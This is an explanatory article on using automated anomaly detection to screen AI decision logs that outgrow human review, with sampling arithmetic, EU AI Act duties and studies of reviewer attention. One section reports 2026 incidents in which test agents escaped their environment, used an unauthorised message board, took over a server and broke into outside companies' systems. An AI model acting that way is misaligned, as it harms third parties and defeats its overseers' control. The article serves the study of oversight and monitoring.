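# Automated anomaly detection in AI decision logs that are too large for people to review

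## What AI decision logs record and what counts as an anomaly

A decision log is a record of an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions and circumstances that an organisation keeps so people can check the system's decisions later. Anomaly detection uses statistical and machine-learning methods to find items in a dataset that depart from a stated definition of normal. In the 1980s, computer security researchers proposed using it to detect intruders. Organisations now apply it to decision logs because a busy system produces far more records than its operators can read, and they need a way to choose which ones a person should review.

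Take an invented insurer whose AI system decides 1,000,000 claims a day. One decision in 10,000 is faulty, meaning wrong, harmful or against the rules. That makes 100 faulty decisions a day among 999,900 sound ones. The insurer has 20 reviewers, and each can check 100 records a day with care, so people can look at 2,000 of the million. Nobody at the insurer knows in advance which 100 decisions are the faulty ones. (In real life nobody would know that there are exactly 100, either, but fixing the number makes the arithmetic possible.)

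### Two kinds of record

A log's contents depend on the kind of system that produced it. A conventional scoring system computes a number from a fixed set of inputs and compares it with a threshold. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and calls tools, such as a database search or a payment service. The ordered record of one agent run is called a trace, or a "trajectory" in some papers. Here is how one small claim, for a burst pipe and a plumber's bill of €1,240, might look in each kind of log.

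| | Scoring system's record | Agent's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Input or request | Home policy; water damage; €1,240 claimed; excess €250; one earlier claim; two photos | Instruction to check whether the policy covers the claim and, if so, to pay it |
| System | Claims model, version 4.2 | Language model, its version and its standing instructions |
| Working | Score 0.83 for "valid claim"; threshold 0.75 | Tool call: open the policy. Result: burst pipes covered, excess €250. Tool call: fetch the invoice. Result: €1,240, burst pipe. Tool call: pay €990. Result: success |
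| Permissions | No such field | May read policies and invoices; may pay up to €2,000 |
| Reasoning text | No such field | "Invoice matches the claim and the policy covers burst pipes, so pay the bill less the excess." |
| Outcome | Approval, €990 | Payment of €990 and a message to the customer |
| Time | 09:12:07; 80 milliseconds | 09:12:07 to 09:12:51, with a time for each step and a count of the text processed |

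Every record from the scoring system has the same few fields, so a million of them fit in one table, and methods built for tables apply directly. Traces are less uniform, because one run may take three steps and another sixty, and much of the content is free text. Unlike the score of 0.83, the trace also includes a stated reason, but the model generated that text too, and it may not match what actually drove the payment.

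### What gets into an agent's trace

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies of agent logs that appeared between 2024 and August 2026. It sorts what a log can contain into five kinds of information. Execution context identifies the agents involved and the state of the task. Inputs and results are the prompts, the arguments passed to each tool and what the tool returned. Runtime metadata covers times, costs and the amount of text processed. Reasoning includes only plans or rationales that the system explicitly stores. Permission information records what the agent had authority to do when it acted.

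The logging systems that the survey compares routinely record context, inputs, results and metadata, but fewer record reasoning and permissions. Wang and colleagues say this is because software can copy operational facts straight from the running program, whereas a developer has to arrange for the system to expose its reasoning or to attach a permission to an action. If the insurer's agent pays €2,600 and the log has no permission field, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent broke a €2,000 limit or had a higher limit, because the trace would be the same in both cases.

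Developers capture this material in two ways. Most build the logging into the agent's own software, for example by wrapping each function in code that records its inputs and outputs, as AgentTrace, one of the systems in the survey, does for agents written in Python. Other developers monitor from outside, at a boundary that the agent's activity has to cross. AgentSight, for example, attaches small probes to the operating system and to the layer that encrypts network traffic, which lets it record model calls and their effects on the machine. Logging from inside captures rich context but misses whatever happens outside the instrumented software. Outside logging covers more activity, but somebody then has to work out which agent and task caused each event. Wang and colleagues found only a few systems that combine the two methods, and patchy coverage of what agents pass to each other, such as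 tasks.

Agent frameworks arrange the same events in different ways, so analysts convert traces into a common format before comparing them. According to the survey, a uniform structure does not guarantee a uniform meaning. For example, one framework might fill a "result" field with the tool's reply, while another fills it with the agent's summary of that reply. Some tools also fill gaps in the traces. Watson, another system in the survey, reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. This may help a reviewer, but the reconstruction is a guess, and an oddity in it may come from the guessing rather than the run. Analysts should keep it separate from text that the agent produced during the run.

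### Why the logs exist, and what EU law requires

Engineers use logs to find out why a run failed or what it cost, and claims handlers need them when a customer complains. Companies that hand work to agents also need a record of what the agents did. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, which Wang and colleagues cite, 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, and 21% reported having a mature way of governing them.

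There is also a legal reason in the European Union. The AI Act of 2024 distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service, from deployers, who use a system under their own authority; Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current definitions. An insurer that builds and runs its own claims system is both. The Act's logging and oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include certain regulated products and their safety components (Annex I) and a list of sensitive uses (Annex III). For insurance, Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover but not claims handling, so the invented insurer's system may well not be high-risk. If it were, five of the Act's articles would matter.

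Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The events are those relevant to finding situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. According to *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, a log of individual decisions serves each purpose by letting engineers trace the inputs behind unwanted behaviour, watch for drift (a change over time in the inputs, the outputs or the relation between them) and follow the system's operation.

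Article 12 lists required fields only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must hold at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. What it requires of other systems is disputed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough wherever people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, bad handovers or oversight that nobody really exercised. At the insurer, a log might show that a reviewer confirmed a refusal but not whether the reviewer opened the photos. The criticism seems fair as a point about how useful such logs are, but it is less clear whether they would also fail the legal test.

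Article 14, as quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* page, requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Human Oversight*, a companion to the engineering guide, interprets this as including the ability to detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance, and gives dashboard warnings as an example.

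Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* page has the deployer's version. Deployers must also monitor the system in operation and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The wording in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* makes explicit that they remain free to organise their own staff and resources for this work. Financial institutions, including insurers, meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial services law.

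Article 72 also requires post-market monitoring. A provider must follow a written plan to collect and review experience from the use of its system, so that it can spot any need for corrective action.

None of these five articles requires a person to read every record. The closest is Article 14(5), which requires people to verify a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it covers only one kind of system. For everything else, the Act requires logs and effective oversight, and these articles don't specify what share of records to read or faults to catch. An insurer could therefore choose automated screening with human review of the alerts, but it would still have to show that the arrangement works. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, warns deployers that an organisational chart is not sufficient evidence. The evidence it lists instead is a named reviewer, the reviewer's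 authority to decide, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were running late. The wording of the four articles did not change. A system already in use by the new dates comes under the Act only once its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

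Article 72 has formally applied since August 2026 because the amendment did not postpone its chapter. The amendment did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, however, and until those rules apply, the monitoring duty covers few systems. This is an inference from the dates; the regulation does not state it. The European Union also replaced a planned binding template for the monitoring plan with guidance, which the Commission must issue by 2 September 2027.

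### Three types of anomaly

An anomaly is a record, a sequence or a group of records that departs from a stated baseline. The baseline is the data, model or rule that defines what counts as normal. Statisticians usually distinguish three types of anomaly.

A point anomaly stands out by itself. If the insurer's system pays €400,000 on a mobile phone policy, a reviewer can see that the record is odd without further information.

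A contextual anomaly is unusual only given its circumstances. A €9,000 claim for storm damage to a roof is ordinary in the week after a gale, but strange if it comes from a town that has had a month of still, dry weather. A detector can catch this only if the log records the date and place of the damage and someone links it to weather data.

A collective anomaly is a group of records that is unusual even though each record looks ordinary. Suppose the insurer requires photos for any car repair above €500, and in one afternoon the system approves 300 repairs from the same garage, all between €480 and €499. A reviewer who checked those records one at a time would probably pass all 300. The trace of a single agent run can also contain a collective anomaly. Opening a customer's file, exporting it and changing the customer's email address may each be routine for a claims agent, but all three in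 a row during a claim for a cracked windscreen would be worth reviewing.

### An anomaly is not the same as a fault

An anomaly is a fact about how a record compares with a baseline, and a computer can work it out from the log. A fault is a fact about whether the decision was right, which may depend on things that the log does not hold, such as what actually happened to the pipe. The two overlap only in part:

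| | Fault | Sound decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Anomaly** | The system pays €48,000 on a €480 claim because of a misplaced decimal point | The system correctly pays €310,000 for a vintage car lost in a museum fire, the first such claim in the log |
| **Not an anomaly** | The system refuses a €900 claim after misclassifying a sudden burst as a slow leak; the score and the reason code match thousands of correct refusals | The system pays €220 for a chipped windscreen |

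A detector of unusual records will find the decimal error. It will also flag the vintage car, which takes a reviewer some time to check but does no harm. The refused water claim is a much worse problem because nothing in the record sets it apart, so no adjustment of the detector will move it to the top of the list. If the system makes the same mistake often enough, such refusals become part of the baseline, and a correct payment for a burst pipe may look unusual. A detector also can't find decisions that were never logged.

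The usefulness of anomaly detection depends on what share of the faults in a given log look unusual. That share is presumably high for decimal errors, but it may be close to zero for subtle misreadings of a policy.

### Scores, embeddings and error rates

Most detectors give each record an anomaly score, a number for how far it departs from the baseline. A very simple score counts how many standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) a record is from the average. If the insurer's travel claims average €800 with a standard deviation of €400, a claim for €2,400 scores (2,400 − 800) ÷ 400 = 4, which is far from the average. Against a baseline of all the insurer's claims, with an average of €2,000 and a standard deviation of €3,000, the same claim scores about 0.13 and looks ordinary. The choice of baseline can therefore change which records look unusual, even when the scoring method stays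 the same. The insurer then sets a threshold, and each record that scores above it becomes an alert, which is a record (or group of records) that the detector passes on for review.

Free text needs another step because descriptions can't be subtracted from one another like numbers. Software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that places similar texts near each other. "A pipe burst and flooded the kitchen" and "water came through the ceiling from broken plumbing upstairs" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be close together and far from that of a report of a stolen bicycle. The distance between a new text and its nearest neighbours can then serve as an anomaly score. This score can mislead when texts share wording or a topic but differ in meaning. "The door was locked" and "the door was not locked" may have nearly identical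 embeddings, even though the difference can decide a theft claim.

Four figures measure a detector's performance. Suppose the insurer's detector sends reviewers 2,000 records in one day, as many as they have time to check, and 60 of them are faults.

| Measure | How to calculate it | The insurer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Faults ÷ all records | 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Recall | Flagged faults ÷ all faults | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
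| Precision | Flagged faults ÷ all alerts | 60 ÷ 2,000 = 3% |
| False-positive rate | Flagged sound records ÷ all sound records | 1,940 ÷ 999,900 ≈ 0.19% |

The base rate describes the log, and the other three figures describe the detector. The false-positive rate of 0.19% is misleading when quoted alone, because on the same day 97 of every 100 alerts that reviewers open are for sound decisions, and 40 of the 100 faults never reach a reviewer.

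## How much of a log people can review

By 1980 computers were already producing more log records than security staff could read. *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (James P. Anderson Co., 1980) is a study of this problem for an unnamed customer with several mainframes. The customer's machines kept an audit trail, a record of who had run which job, when, and with which files, but it was mainly for accounting. Most of the reports went to data processing staff, and few suited a security officer's needs. Anyone who turned to the raw records was "overwhelmed with data", much of it useless for security.

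James P. Anderson Co. proposed to cut the volume of records before anyone read them. A program would pick out the records of users on a watch list, merge them into one summary per session, and compare each summary with the same user's history. A session whose computer time, for instance, was more than 2.58 standard deviations from that user's average would go into an exception report. The firm suggested sampling everyone else, ideally by examining a subset of users in detail for a few weeks. It expected nearly all the exceptions to be harmless, so it designed a second program that would let the officer call up the detailed records behind any exception.

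Wetmore (1993), in *Paradigms for the Reduction of Audit Trails*, observed that the developers of intrusion-detection software assumed security officers would inspect the logs as well as the software's verdict, but most administrators relied on the verdict alone.

### The arithmetic at the insurer

The argument for screening AI decision logs automatically is the same as it was in 1980, except that there are now more records. It has three premises: records arrive faster than people can check them, unread records accumulate, and people read too small a share to find rare faults.

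The insurer's reviewers can read 2,000 records a day, which is 0.2% of the day's log, and each reviewer has just under five minutes per record in an eight-hour day. The claims model took 80 milliseconds to decide the burst-pipe claim, and at that pace one copy of it could decide a million claims in about 22 hours. Reading all of them in a day would take 10,000 reviewers. If the number of claims doubled, the insurer could start a second copy of the model, but it would need another 10,000 reviewers to keep reading every record.

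Every day 998,000 records go unread. The 20 reviewers would need 500 working days to read one day's log. If the insurer kept its logs for six months, the EU AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, it would hold about 180 million records, of which people would have read about 360,000. The backlog matters because a customer whose claim the system wrongly refused gets no money until somebody opens the record or the customer complains, and whatever caused the refusal keeps causing others.

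Whether 0.2% is too little depends on how rare the faults are. Suppose the reviewers choose their records at random. If p is the base rate, the chance that any one record is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that all n records in the sample are sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the insurer, p is 0.0001 and n is 2,000, which gives 1 − 0.9999^2,000, or about 18%. On roughly four days out of five the reviewers open 2,000 records and every one of them is sound. Over five working days the chance rises to 63%. For a 95% chance they need about 30,000 records, which is 15 days' work. (A handy approximation for 95% is n = 3 ÷ p.)

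These figures are optimistic because they assume that anyone who opens a faulty record recognises the fault. They also describe the chance of finding one fault, which is much easier than finding most of them. On an average day, the 2,000 records that people review contain only 0.2 of the 100 faults.

### More people, slower systems and smaller piles

An insurer could hire more reviewers, but the benefit would be roughly proportional to the cost. Forty reviewers would read 0.4% of the log and have a 33% chance each day of seeing a fault. Ten thousand could read the whole log, but with 100 faults a day among them, each would come across one only about every 100 working days. People are poor at staying alert for something that rare, so even 10,000 reviewers would miss some faults. If the existing 20 read ten times as fast, they would cover 2% of the log and in theory raise the daily chance to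 86%, but they would have less than 30 seconds for each record, which is barely enough to open the photos.

Slowing the system helps little unless the insurer slows it nearly to the reviewers' pace. At half speed, people read 0.4% of the decisions. At 2,000 decisions a day they read all of them, but the queue grows by 998,000 customers a day. It is more practical to hold only some actions, such as payments above a certain amount, until a person approves them. This is worth doing where a mistake is hard to reverse, because the reviewer can catch it before it does harm. These approvals still use up review capacity, so the insurer can't hold more than 2,000 decisions a day.

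Another option is to read only the cases with the most at stake. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, recommend that companies match the intensity of monitoring to the risk of each use, because an agent summarising meeting notes needs less attention than one running compliance checks on a loan. They complain that companies currently decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets. Suppose 1,500 of the insurer's claims that day are for more than €25,000. The reviewers can read all of them and 500 others.

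Reviewing large claims protects the insurer against its most expensive mistakes, but it may not find more mistakes than reviewing a random sample. If faults are no more common among large claims than small ones, 1,500 large claims a day contain 0.15 faults on average, the same as 1,500 claims drawn at random. Reviewers would never see the wrongly refused €900 water claim or the 300 car repairs priced just under €500, since each repair looks like a low-stakes case. Choosing by stakes works best where someone can tell in advance which decisions could do serious harm, and the amount of a claim is only a rough guide to that.

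Random sampling is better than the 18% figure makes it look, because the result depends so heavily on how common the fault is.

| Base rate | Faults a day | Chance that 2,000 random records include at least one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 86% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 18% | About 30,000 |

If a new version of the claims model wrongly refused one claim in 100, three reviewers would probably notice on the first day, and all 20 together would have about 20 examples to show the engineers. The insurer doesn't need an anomaly detector to find a fault that common. A random sample also lets the insurer estimate how often faults occur in the records that nobody reads, which it can't do by reviewing only large claims.

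Even when faults are rare, finding one may be enough. If a single software error causes all 100 of the daily faults, the reviewer who finds one can tell the engineers what to search for, and they can find the others in the log. Finding the first would take five and a half days on average, and the insurer would have made about 550 faulty decisions by then. But if ten unrelated errors cause ten faults a day each, it would take about 50 days on average to find a fault caused by any particular error. Sampling therefore works worst when there are many different rare faults, especially if any one of them can do serious damage in less than 50 days.

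Srikumar and Nguyen also point to a kind of sampling that network engineers use, in which the equipment logs only one packet of data in every 1,000. The two cite it because storing and processing every step of every agent can cost more than a company is willing to pay. But an insurer that logs only 0.2% of steps can't go back to the other 99.8% when it learns of a problem, as it could if it had kept a full log and read only 0.2% of it.

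### What happened to code review at one firm

The number of reviewers has so far been hypothetical. A real organisation might respond to more AI output by finding more reviewers, or the reviewers might turn out not to matter much. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized software company through an increase in AI output. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can check before it is merged into the program.

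The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect on output, the researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they adopted AI tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in those months. Output rose by about 12% on adoption and kept growing with use. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

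Reviewing did not keep up. The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people acting as reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The changes in reviewing were as follows:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
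| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers who commented were no faster than before. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 73 hours from first commit to merging in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the volume grew. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by bypassing human reviewers.

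The code did not get visibly worse. The share of pull requests that engineers merged stayed roughly level, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers opened more bug fixes, but they also opened more new features. The two increases differed by 0.3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by only 0.6 points after two weeks.

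He and colleagues interpret this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their measures miss service failures, code that becomes harder to maintain, and defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. The figures on reviewing show one trend at one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so other changes there could have contributed.

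The study supports the claim that output can outgrow review capacity even when an organisation adds reviewers. It does not show that less human reading leads to more faults. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or many of the earlier human reviews may not have caught much. The case is also much milder than the insurer's, because people at this company still looked at two changes in three.

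*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human review in the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady throughout. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few prolific accounts cause it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

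AI-written code may also take longer to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises work by Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds did not rise, but AI-written changes spent about 20% longer in review. If agent traces also took longer to check at the insurer, 100 careful checks a day would be an overestimate for them.

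### How long the 2026 agent incidents went unnoticed

Several AI companies discovered in 2026 that their own agents had done things nobody had authorised. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before it was caught. OpenAI and Anthropic took days, weeks or months to discover what their agents had done, and both companies have published dates.

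In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August 2026, describes what its staff saw and when.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board |
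| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert led responders to an internal server that agents had taken over | Staff took the server offline and tightened access; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
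| 19–20 July | A third alert led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI connected the two events, told Hugging Face and stopped the test |

The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI took seven to nine days to discover that its own models were responsible. The discovery came 55 days after the first signs in late May.

The volume of the logs explains little of this delay. People had read and investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings, and the company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company also had records of the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of runs, which it reviewed after the incident.

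OpenAI needed an automated monitor because nobody could have read millions of runs by hand. It had one that examined the models' recorded reasoning, but used it mainly on internal coding work and largely left out research runs. OpenAI believes its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company was assessing its own tool and already knew what to look for, but its estimate still suggests that the earlier monitor's limited coverage was a bigger problem than the number of runs.

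Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked about reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. If those reports are accurate, log volume does not explain what the company missed in those tests.

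A group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective later traced agents, apparently OpenAI's, to a German wiki. According to Fortune's article of 7 September 2026 on their findings, the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. If so, the company knew about the agents, but it took time for anyone else to find out. Two days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the group had identified more sites.

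Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded attack events to analyse and tried to use AI models for the job, according to The Record. At the insurer's pace, 20 people would need eight and a half days to read that many.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for between 12 and 16 weeks. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything themselves.

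The transcripts had existed all along, and there were enough of them for the limits on human review to matter. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so a random sample of 2,000 would have had only an 8% chance of including any of them. One person working at the insurer's pace would need more than 1,400 days to read all the transcripts. Anthropic found the incidents within two days, presumably by using software to review most of the log.

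That speed is also the reason not to blame the three-month delay on volume alone. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environments, both believed that the models had no internet access, so neither had a reason to look for signs of it. Anthropic lists checks that could have exposed the mistake sooner, including testing the internet connections beforehand, monitoring the logs in real time and reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly. Testing the connections would not have involved reading a log, and it would have taken the same effort for a hundred runs as for 141,006.

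## How well people spot rare faults

The sampling figures so far assume that a reviewer who opens a faulty record recognises the fault. Psychologists have found several reasons to doubt this. Attention declines during long, monotonous work, people miss more targets when targets are rare, and people tend to accept an answer that a machine has already given them. These problems could all affect the same reviewer at once, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

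### Attention during a long watch

People detect a smaller share of targets the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step, in sessions that could last more than two hours. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, describes a robust decline after the first half hour, whether people were watching or listening. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes.

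A fall in detection can mean that people have become worse at telling targets from everything else, or that they now want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of sensitivity called d′:

d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound records flagged)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose one of the insurer's reviewers catches fewer faults later in the day:

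| | Faults caught | Sound records flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Later, if the reviewer has become more reluctant to report | 65% | 2% | 2.4 |
| Later, if the reviewer has become worse at telling faults apart | 65% | 5% | 2.0 |

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people become less sensitive to faults or more reluctant to report them. Some early investigators suggested that sensitivity falls more when events arrive quickly and that reluctance is the main problem when they arrive slowly. Klein and Feltmate also discuss the possibility that people stop paying attention for a while, which reduces both correct and false reports and is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two effects. An insurer could ask a reluctant reviewer to report more doubtful cases, but this wouldn't help a reviewer who has stopped reading.

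The decline may be smaller for decision logs than for clock hands, because a claim stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, while a double step is over in a moment. The established job closest to log review is probably that of the security analysts in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, who need sustained attention to find the real alerts in long lists of mostly false ones.

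### When almost every record is sound

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even in sessions too short to cause much fatigue. This is called the low-prevalence effect (prevalence means the base rate). In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target and varied the share of images that contained one. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images had one and 30% when only 1% did.

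Later experiments found the effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage scans and mammograms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when prevalence is 10% or below. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may not be the only cause. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts prevalence in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%, and the insurer's base rate is 0.01%.

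People may miss rare targets because they give up each search sooner when they seldom find anything. They may also need more evidence before they call something a target, or be worse at directing their eyes towards things that resemble one. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at target prevalences of 10% and 50%. As their title indicates, they mainly attribute the misses to wandering attention.

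If the insurer's reviewers missed 30% of the faults they saw, their daily chance of finding at least one in a random sample would fall from 18% to about 13%. Automated screening would make faults more common in the records they review, but still rare. The detector in the earlier example raised the proportion of faults to 3%, and at the same miss rate reviewers would recognise 42 of the 60 faults it passed on.

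The 30% comes from experiments on a rather different task, in which people often spend a few seconds looking for a known shape, such as a T among Ls. Having nearly five minutes should help a claims reviewer, but the reviewer may not know what the fault will look like, which should make it harder to spot.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking the evidence. In simulated cockpit experiments, people with a usually reliable aid missed problems it failed to report and followed its wrong advice even when their other instruments contradicted it. Unlike the vigilance decrement, automation bias can affect reviewers from the first record they check.

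Nearly every record in a decision log shows the system's decision, which may influence the reviewer. For example, the insurer's system refused the €900 water claim because it mistook a sudden burst for a slow leak. The reviewer sees "refused: gradual leak" above the plumber's invoice, so they may read the invoice for signs of a leak and find some, because burst and leaking pipes damage floors in much the same way. An agent's trace may be even more persuasive, since it can include a fluent explanation of why the refusal was right.

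A reviewer who confirmed every decision without reading any of them would be right 99.99% of the time and would never find a fault. The insurer should therefore judge these reviewers by the share of faults they catch, not by their overall accuracy.

To measure automation bias, the insurer could give two groups of reviewers the same records, including some known faults, and show the system's decision to only one group. The difference in how many faults the two groups missed would be the effect of seeing the decision. Everyday review data can't isolate this effect. For example, at the software company that He and colleagues studied, the rise in approvals without comment could be due to trust in AI, lack of time or better code.

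### Signatures and reviews at Cigna

Sometimes an employer's procedure leaves reviewers little to do except agree. Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check claims for about 50 low-cost tests and treatments. Software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary, and pays the claim if it is. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who can sign off on the denial. Cigna says the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks and involves no algorithms or AI. Even if it involves no AI, the doctor is still confirming a machine's output, and so faces the same problem as someone reviewing an AI's decisions.

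In March 2023 ProPublica reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff, that Cigna's doctors had used this process to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. One person reading at the invented insurer's pace would need 3,000 working days. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Another, who had left the company, said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials at a time. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims sent for denial lacked information as basic as the patient's race and gender, so spending longer on each one might not have helped.

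One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test that had correctly diagnosed a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor then reviewed his records and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The process took seven months. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, according to a company document that ProPublica cites, so appeals would reveal few such mistakes.

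Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that presents both sides' positions, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no alternative. It says its medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial.

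The filing belongs to a lawsuit that patients brought in 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using PxDx. On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected that interpretation, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He allowed some claims of breach of duty and unfair competition to proceed. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms entitling them to the money. He also dismissed three of the six named plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their claims.

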